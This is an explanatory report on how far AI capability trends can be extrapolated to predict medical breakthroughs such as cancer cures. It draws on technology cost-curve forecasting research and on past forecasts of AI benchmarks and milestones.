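# When AI progress makes a cancer breakthrough a near-term prospect: how far capability trends can be extrapolated

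## What is being predicted, and what near-term and speculative mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly in the 2020s, and several heads of AI companies infer from this that cures for major diseases will follow within about ten years. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, called such a timeline impossible, and other doctors also objected, as Constantin reported in *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* (2026).

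The prediction "AI will cure cancer" can mean several things. Cancer is any disease in which abnormal cells divide uncontrollably, and Cancer Research UK counts more than 200 types in *What is cancer?* The Christie, an English cancer hospital, tells patients in *Types of cancer* that each type has its own name and treatment. The weakest reading of the prediction requires only that some people be cured of some types, which doctors have long been able to do, while the strongest requires a cure for every type. The phrase "relics of the past" is close to the strongest reading.

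Predictions can also be about different stages of progress, and it helps to distinguish five: help with research, a laboratory-confirmed finding, a drug in human trials, an approved treatment, and fewer deaths.

Help with research means AI does part of the scientists' work faster or better. The drug company Novo Nordisk says AI cut the number of rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule from around eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. Together, those changes would cut the total from about 64 weeks to 12. The figures are the company's own, and they measure time saved, so we can learn little from them about whether the drugs are any better.

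At the next stage, AI proposes something about biology and a laboratory experiment confirms it. Lauterbach gave what is probably an example in *Lauterbach zu KI* (2024), an interview with the German broadcaster WDR. He said that scientists had searched for 35 years for new drugs against methicillin-resistant bacteria, which survive the best antibiotics, and that researchers at Harvard and the Broad Institute then used AI to find an important lead within months. His account is secondhand and leaves out the experiments, and the lead still has to be developed into a medicine.

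Drugs are tested in people in three phases. Phase 1 trials give a drug to between 20 and 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 trials test for first signs of an effect in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials are meant to prove the effect in 300 to 3,000. These figures come from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The psoriasis pill zasocitinib has come through all three phases. Its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, reported Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA is due to decide on the drug in the first quarter of 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because the firm that discovered it, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics.

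An approved treatment is one that a regulator allows doctors to prescribe, but its benefit may be small. This example comes from ordinary medicine because, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of October 2026. In *Artificial intelligence and mRNA vaccines are not going to cure cancer*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad discusses Provenge, an approved vaccine that treats an existing cancer. Patients who received it in the trial lived four months longer than the comparison group. Prasad thinks even that benefit may not be real, because patients in the comparison group whose cancer worsened then got the vaccine instead of standard therapy, which may have harmed them.

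Deaths fall only when a treatment works well and reaches most of the people who need it. Fortune (2025) recounts that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. That rise is an example of success at the last stage, and it happened without today's AI. For cancer, success would mean reducing the more than 188,000 deaths a week reported by Transformer, a publication about AI.

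### The argument from trends

The case for early cures is based mostly on the pace of AI and little on the state of medicine. Investors hope that problems that looked intractable will become solvable as models grow more powerful, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, stated this dependence on a trend explicitly in a 2025 blog post quoted by Transformer. He wrote that if AI "stays on the trajectory that we think it will", then perhaps ten gigawatts of computing power will be enough for it to work out how to cure cancer.

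Written out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI capability has risen steeply.
2. People who called earlier AI milestones far-off were wrong.
3. The rise in capability will continue.
4. Greater capability yields medical breakthroughs.
5. So medical breakthroughs are near.

The strength of the argument depends on what "breakthrough" means. If it means help with research, the fourth premise is easy to support, since drug companies already report such help, but the conclusion is modest. The conclusion would be momentous if "breakthrough" meant fewer deaths, but very little evidence supports the fourth premise in that sense. The argument misleads anyone who accepts the premise in the first sense and draws the conclusion in the second.

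Lauterbach seems to accept most of the list but reject the ending. He disagrees with Amodei about how quickly capability turns into cures. In an interview, Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Lauterbach*, he says that AI progress is accelerating and that AI programs are increasingly learning to improve themselves. According to ExtremNews' *Lauterbach*, he predicted while he was health minister that medicine would essentially cure cancer and dementia, or make them rare, in 20 to 30 years, partly because of AI.

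### The measured series, the rule and the link

Extrapolation means continuing a measured trend beyond its last data point to predict a future value. AI capability trends don't measure cancer breakthroughs, so using them to predict one requires three parts. The first is a measured series, which supports the claim that capability has risen. The second is a rule for continuing the series, which supports the claim that capability will keep rising. The third is a link between capability and breakthroughs, which supports the claim that one yields the other. Each claim needs different evidence.

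The series for AI usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to score AI systems. Another measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To check that capability has really risen, researchers would want to see gains on problems that were unpublished when the system's training ended, because the system may have seen older problems with their answers. They would also want measures from independent groups to agree. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so the curve flattens near the top even if the systems are still improving.

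The most common rule for continuing the series is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. If it starts at *N* and has a doubling time of *d* months, it reaches *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. With a doubling time of six months, it doubles ten times in five years and grows 1,024-fold. With a doubling time of eight months, it doubles seven and a half times and grows about 181-fold. A two-month error in the estimated doubling time can therefore change the five-year forecast by a factor of nearly six.

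The other danger is that the growth runs into a limit. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off, and the two are hard to distinguish from early data. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double every period, one without limit and the other on a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000. After five periods they are 32 and 31, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten periods they are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are 32,768 and 970.

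A good fit to past data is therefore weak support for the claim that the rise will continue. Better evidence concerns what drives the growth (money, chips, electricity, training data and researchers' ideas) and how much of each remains. Anthropic gives another reason to expect growth, which is that each new version of Claude speeds the development of the next. Its share-offering documents state this, and also that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. But the share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of how fast development is going. If the feedback were strong and growing, we would expect doubling times on outside measures to shrink. If they stay constant, the extra help may only be offsetting the growing difficulty of the work.

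The evidence is thinnest for the link between AI capability and medical progress. The obvious check is whether medical output rises when AI capability does. CNA reports that researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in human trials in March 2026, up from around 117 eight months earlier. If that growth were exponential, the count would double in about 57 months. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and drugs take years to reach a trial, so the count mostly reflects what older and weaker AI could do. It doesn't refute the link, but anyone who expects a surge in AI-designed medicines is assuming a link that this count does not yet show.

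Amodei has made a similar concession. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he told the medical news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, and blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure of science.

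Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, gives one reason to suspect that the link between AI progress and a cancer breakthrough is weak. She compares a drug to a key and the protein it acts on to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials fit their locks, which turn out to be the wrong ones for the disease, as Hindustan Times explains. Designing better molecules won't fix that unless AI also gets better at finding what drives an illness. Good evidence for the link would be new AI-discovered drug targets that held up in patients, or a clearly higher success rate for AI-designed drugs in Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials.

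Even a sound link does not give a date by itself, because getting from a discovery to a patient takes time. In a letter to investors that Constantin quotes, Anthropic says its AI can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". But a trial that measures whether patients stay in remission for five years still takes at least five years. Hindustan Times reports that Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects that within a decade AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight. A drug that entered development at the end of 2026 would arrive around 2038 at the present average, and around 2034 if the faster pace applied at once.

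### Base rates and the choice of comparison class

The remaining premise, that people wrongly called earlier AI milestones far-off, is about a base rate, meaning how often predictions or projects of the same kind have come true in the past. Testing it requires a full list of dated forecasts made in advance, including the hopeful ones that failed. You can't work out a rate from a few famous sceptics who were wrong, because nobody keeps a list of the sceptics who were right. Even if the full record showed that experts tend to be too gloomy about AI, that would bear on cancer only if curing a disease were the same kind of thing as passing an AI milestone.

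Which past cases count as the same kind is the choice of a comparison class, and it can settle the answer before any other evidence comes in. Consider a cancer vaccine whose developers used machine learning, such as the one from the company Moderna. Over the past 50 years researchers have studied hundreds of vaccines that treat cancer, and the FDA has approved one, by Prasad's count. That is a base rate below 1%. Among all drugs that enter human trials, the share that win approval is about 8%, the starting figure that Narasimhan hopes AI will lift to 12%. For companies built around AI, 45% of drugs advance from Phase 2, against 29% across the industry, although PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* cautions that the data are limited. (This last pair covers a single phase, so it is not a chance of approval and one can't set it directly beside the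 other two.)

The vaccine belongs to all of these classes. Prasad would say the first is the right one, because earlier vaccines could already target a chosen feature of the tumour and still failed, so better targeting will not help. An optimist would reply that old failures are weak evidence about a new technology. No formula settles which class to use. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, so it is sensible to try several and see whether the forecast stays about the same.

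### Working definitions

"Near-term" and "speculative" have no agreed meaning in this debate, so this report defines them as follows. An outcome is near-term if it is more likely than not within about five years and every step it needs has already worked at least once. An outcome is speculative if it depends on at least one step that has not yet worked. Some outcomes are neither. For example, an ordinary cancer drug that a laboratory starts developing today needs no untried step, but the industry estimates, according to CNA, that bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years.

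An outcome is speculative if there is no record from which anyone could estimate its date, though it may still happen, even soon. FDA approval of a first drug developed with substantial help from AI looks near-term, since zasocitinib has already passed Phase 3 and regulators approve new drugs every year. The end of cancer within a decade is speculative, because it depends on a speed-up of biology that Amodei himself says has not yet arrived. A cure for one more of the 200 or so types of cancer could be either near-term or speculative, depending on how well scientists already understand that type.

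## Cost curves: the best-tested kind of technological extrapolation

Researchers have tested forecasts of production costs more thoroughly than any other technological forecasts. Solar panels, computer memory, plastics and beer have all become cheaper along fairly regular curves, and old price records let researchers test forecasts by hindcasting. They pick a past year, forecast later costs using only data from before that year, and compare the forecast with what happened. This is stricter than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a rule can fit past data closely and still predict the next year badly.

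### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six rules would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. The two best-known rules are Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year: *y* = *B* × e^(−*mt*), where *t* is time in years and *m* is the rate of decline. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage every time total production doubles: *y* = *B* × *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is the number of units ever made. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

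Moore's law suggests that progress simply comes with time, while Wright's law fits the idea that people learn by making things. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind because production also grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry in the sample. If *x* grows at a steady rate *g*, the two laws make the same prediction, with *m* = *w* × *g*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports that the errors of the two laws are highly correlated. So the hindcasts are good evidence that costs keep falling while an industry keeps growing, but weak evidence about what would happen if growth stopped.

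Nagy and colleagues fitted a model to 37,745 forecast errors. Their fitted values imply that a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of forecasting rule. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past costs well but made large, erratic errors on later ones, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

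### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error bars on such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning a quantity that changes each year by a constant average amount plus an unpredictable shock:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the drift (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and *n* is the shock, whose typical size is *K*. Shocks accumulate in this model. If a shortage of materials pushes the cost up this year, the forecaster starts next year from the higher cost and doesn't expect it to return to an old trend line.

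To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, and then extends that drift from the latest cost. There are two sources of error. The future shocks add up to a variance of *K*²*τ*. The estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that mistake for *τ* years, which contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the spread of the forecast:

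spread = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

When the forecast horizon *τ* is longer than the historical record *m*, the second term is larger than the first, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate of progress.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had a long record of 33 yearly changes, with an average fall in cost of about 10% a year and a *K* of 0.15. Ten years ahead, the spread is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54, so the actual cost would typically be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast. If a technology had the same drift and *K* but only five yearly changes on record, the spread would be 0.15 × √(10 + 100/5), or 0.82, and the factor would be 2.3. The table applies the same calculation to something that costs $100 today. Its ranges should contain the actual cost about two times in three.

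| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range from 5 years of data | Range from 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | $38–97 | $42–87 |
| 10 | $37 | $16–84 | $21–63 |
| 20 | $14 | $3–61 | $6–32 |

These ranges are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts, each made from five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because each year's change tends to resemble the previous year's. Correcting for this raises the ten-year factors to roughly 2.1 for the long record and 2.9 for the short one. A short record also gives a poor estimate of *K*, which widens the range further.

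In practice, errors shrank as the researchers lengthened the record to 16 years, which suggests that rates of progress were stable enough for old data to stay useful. There was some sign that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast beyond about 11 years, although far fewer technologies have records long enough to test this.

The sample makes extrapolation look more reliable than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because they showed no clear improvement over their full records. A forecaster working decades ago could not have known which ones to remove. The cost of nuclear power rose, and for several decades expert forecasts of it in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. The results therefore apply to technologies that are already known to be improving.

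Among the 53 remaining technologies, those whose costs fell fastest also tended to have the largest shocks (the highest *K*). A forecast from a steep trend may therefore have wider error bars than one from a gentle trend with an equally long record.

### Solar deployment and the airspeed record

Error bars of this kind account for trends breaking about as often as they did in the sample. They don't show whether a particular trend is about to break, and forecasters have made mistakes in both directions.

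Forecasters repeatedly expected a slowdown in solar power that did not come. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that annual solar capacity additions declined steadily until 2035 in the baseline scenario of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2018 *World Energy Outlook*. Instead, the world added 605 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

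Each year the agency raised its starting point to match actual solar installations, then made the same mistake of assuming that yearly installations would stay at about that level, as *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes. Even the most ambitious scenarios were far too low, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The same article reports that a study of all editions of the Outlook from 1993 to 2022 found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so general ignorance of energy doesn't explain the solar errors.

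Solar growth probably lasted because falling costs kept bringing in new buyers, whose orders paid for more production and more learning. New reasons to build also emerged as earlier ones weakened. In WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026), IEA head Fatih Birol says that environmental policy first drove the growth of renewables, that falling costs then made them competitive in many markets, and that energy security is now the main driver.

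But a plain exponential forecast would have been wrong too. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing at its 1983–2013 average of 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025, solar output grew by about 27% and met a little over 8% of the world's demand for electricity, which is only part of the energy the world uses. They had cautioned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

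The IEA now expects about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That averages 600 GW a year, so the agency is again forecasting flat annual additions. It may be right this time. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports that yearly additions grew by only 12% in 2025 and fell by almost 14% in the United States.

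The airspeed record eventually stopped rising. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes its rise to three or four generations of engine, starting with propellers and then turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limits, and then a better type replaced it. The last type, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. A faster aircraft would have needed another kind of engine, and nobody had enough economic reason or regulatory support to develop one. This is a blogger's summary rather than a history of aviation, but the explanation is plausible.

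Many long exponentials have this structure. *The real cost of sequencing* describes decades of progress in computer hardware as a series of S-curves, one for each innovation, that add up to a roughly exponential trend. Such a trend continues only if the next innovation arrives and someone pays for it, and we can't predict either from the curve alone. In the ramjet's case, an engineer could have calculated its top speed, and an economist could have noticed that its successor had no buyer. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), McNerney, Farmer and Trancik similarly expect cost formulas to fail when the technology changes substantially.

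If nothing is known about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends assuming that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. That is sensible, but only as a default. People are now having the same argument about whether growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is exponential or sigmoid.

### Scoring long-range forecasts

Cost forecasts predict a number, whereas many public predictions are about whether something will happen by a certain date. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, checked 435 predictions that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. It counted a prediction as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

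About 35% of the predictions succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. Events were as likely to happen later than predicted as earlier, which is evidence against a general rule that forecasters are too pessimistic.

Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for forecasts from expert opinion, but this comparison rests on very few documents. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the research organisation RAND. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates ranging from 68% for a NASA report on space to 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the method and how much to the subject or the people who wrote the report.

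In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on its field. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how judges scored 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were judged correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field, including health and biotechnology. Predicting that better AI will soon cure cancer requires forecasting progress in health as well as computing, and the health forecasts were much less accurate.

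### Why these series are easier to forecast

The cost series that researchers have tested share three features. They measure the cost of a physical unit, such as a watt of solar capacity or a kilogram of plastic, that usually stays much the same from one decade to the next, although a modern transistor or television is a different product from an early one. They cover long periods, usually more than a decade and, for milk in the United States, 79 years. They also measure the same quantity that the forecaster wants to predict, so the forecaster doesn't have to infer it from a different one.

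The last of these may matter most. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world's best player in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). A chess rating is not a physical unit, but Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data, and a rating directly measures how well a player does against others.

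DNA sequencing had the fastest progress of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, with the cost of reading a genome falling by more than half in an average year. A forecast of future sequencing prices can start with that price series. Forecasting how many lives cheaper sequencing will save is much harder, because it also requires evidence of how often reading a genome leads to a treatment that works, which the price series doesn't contain.

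## AI milestones that were called far-off and came early

One premise in the argument for early cures is that people who called earlier AI milestones far-off were wrong. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress, so we can check part of this premise against written predictions. It holds up well for tests that AI systems take on a computer, but much less well for other kinds of milestones.

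### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. Some were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The contest rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had known answers.

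Four of the 38 questions were about specific AI achievements. Three of these were about benchmarks. MATH contains competition maths problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY tests how well a system understands long texts. The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

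| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models were improving, so anyone who misjudged that pace would have been wrong about all of them. The table is therefore strong evidence of one large mistake, but much weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI.

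The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. The participants therefore weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they underestimated software but overestimated technologies that require plants to be financed and built.

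The institute also compared individual forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individuals failed to beat either. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly, so the comparison isn't a fair test of forecasting AI in particular. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

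In this tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions about the near future had almost no correlation with what people believed about long-term risks, so we can't use near-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely.

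The other two benchmarks attract less attention. The result on a video recognition test was 75.3%, slightly above the forecast of 73.0%. Forecasters were too optimistic about the last benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. They expected 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

Nearly all of the jump on MATH came from one system, Google's Minerva, whose results appeared on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Benchmark scores often move in jumps, so luck can decide how accurate a forecast for a single date looks. Luck with timing is a weaker excuse for the 2025 forecast, because Minerva nearly reached the predicted score three years early.

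Forecasters who watched the field closely then did better. Steinhardt (2023) scored the predictions for June 2023, including his own, in *AI forecasting two years in*. His forecast was slightly too high for MATH, which reached 69.6%, and too low for MMLU, but both results were well within the range he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did a little better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. He also found that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had initially given a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, having failed to anticipate Minerva. The experts may have done better simply because they heard of Minerva's results in time, which probably explains at least some of the gap between the groups.

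By 2025 the typical forecasting error was even smaller. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter. Their expectations were unusually high, with half expecting machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
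|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be far off about what the scores lead to. The group forecast wider effects less accurately. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when it was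 about 0.6%.

Experts surveyed at the end of 2025 were again too cautious. For the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A reader pointed out in a comment beneath the article that the set held only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five when the forecast for 2026 was about two. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one.

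Even people who forecast AI for a living still sometimes underestimate its progress. In January 2026, the forecaster who writes the AI blog Planned Obsolescence predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete that year, and by early March the prediction looked clearly too low. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* also revisits a prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. The forecaster at first thought this had been refuted too, but then decided the case was more ambiguous.

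The steepest recent rise is on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. Corrections can raise a score, since a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, but they could not plausibly account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%. The scores alone don't show that forecasters were wrong, because that depends on whether anyone had predicted a slower rise.

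### What researchers expected of games, essays and laundry

Before 2016, the board game Go was the usual example of something computers could not yet do. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired in 2014 that beating the best humans might take another ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

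Two months later Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, began surveying researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The 352 respondents gave dates for 32 milestones. Several now look far too late:

- They gave 2026 for a school history essay that would earn high marks, and chatbots were writing such essays by 2023.
- They gave 2024 for writing simple sorting programs in Python. By the end of that year AI systems could repair more than half of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, a much harder job.
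- They gave about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Olympiad gold in 2025 isn't the same achievement, but it is a strong sign that this date was decades too late.

Other predicted dates were about right or too early. The researchers expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker around 2020, and a program beat five top professionals at the same table in 2019. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could do that in 2022.

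The same survey gives a reason to be cautious about such dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is logically much the same question, and the figure was 122 years. Since a change of wording moved the forecast by 77 years, it is hard to say what the experts believed, and therefore hard to say that events proved them wrong.

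A 2019 follow-up survey, reported by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), also showed no sign that faster progress on particular tasks had led researchers to expect an earlier date for machines that outperform humans at everything. The expected date for an AI-written bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034. (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recalculated the 2059 date; Grace and colleagues had originally reported 2049.) But 49 people who answered both surveys moved their combined date for such machines from 2062 to 2076, though that change was not statistically significant in so small a group.

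### Milestones that came late

The best-known mistake of predicting AI milestones too soon dates from 1957, when Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered valuable. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them.

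Simon and Newell's evidence was a handful of working programs, described in a lecture that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes. One program found proofs of theorems, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer in Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. Several others could play chess at a rudimentary level. Simon and Newell admitted that there were still very few such programs, but expected the programs' abilities to grow quickly.

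Chess took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 after enormous gains in computing power. *ComputerChess History* attributes the failed forecast to optimists badly underestimating the complexity of human thought. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon for a citation a year after Deep Blue's victory, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

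Simon had examples of computers doing something for the first time and an impression that research was moving fast, whereas Russell and Norvig had a long series of chess ratings to extend. A first demonstration is good evidence that something is possible, but not of how much work remains. Anyone who predicts a cancer cure from a few striking laboratory results is reasoning more like Simon than like Russell and Norvig.

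Simon's case is famous, so it could be unrepresentative. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

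The experts often disagreed by more than fifty years. The most common prediction, made by 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference. They also rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

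Their explanation is that experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get that feedback every day, while someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets none for most of a career. People who predict benchmark scores a year ahead find out much sooner, which probably helps explain why the forecasts for 2025 were so much better than those of 2021.

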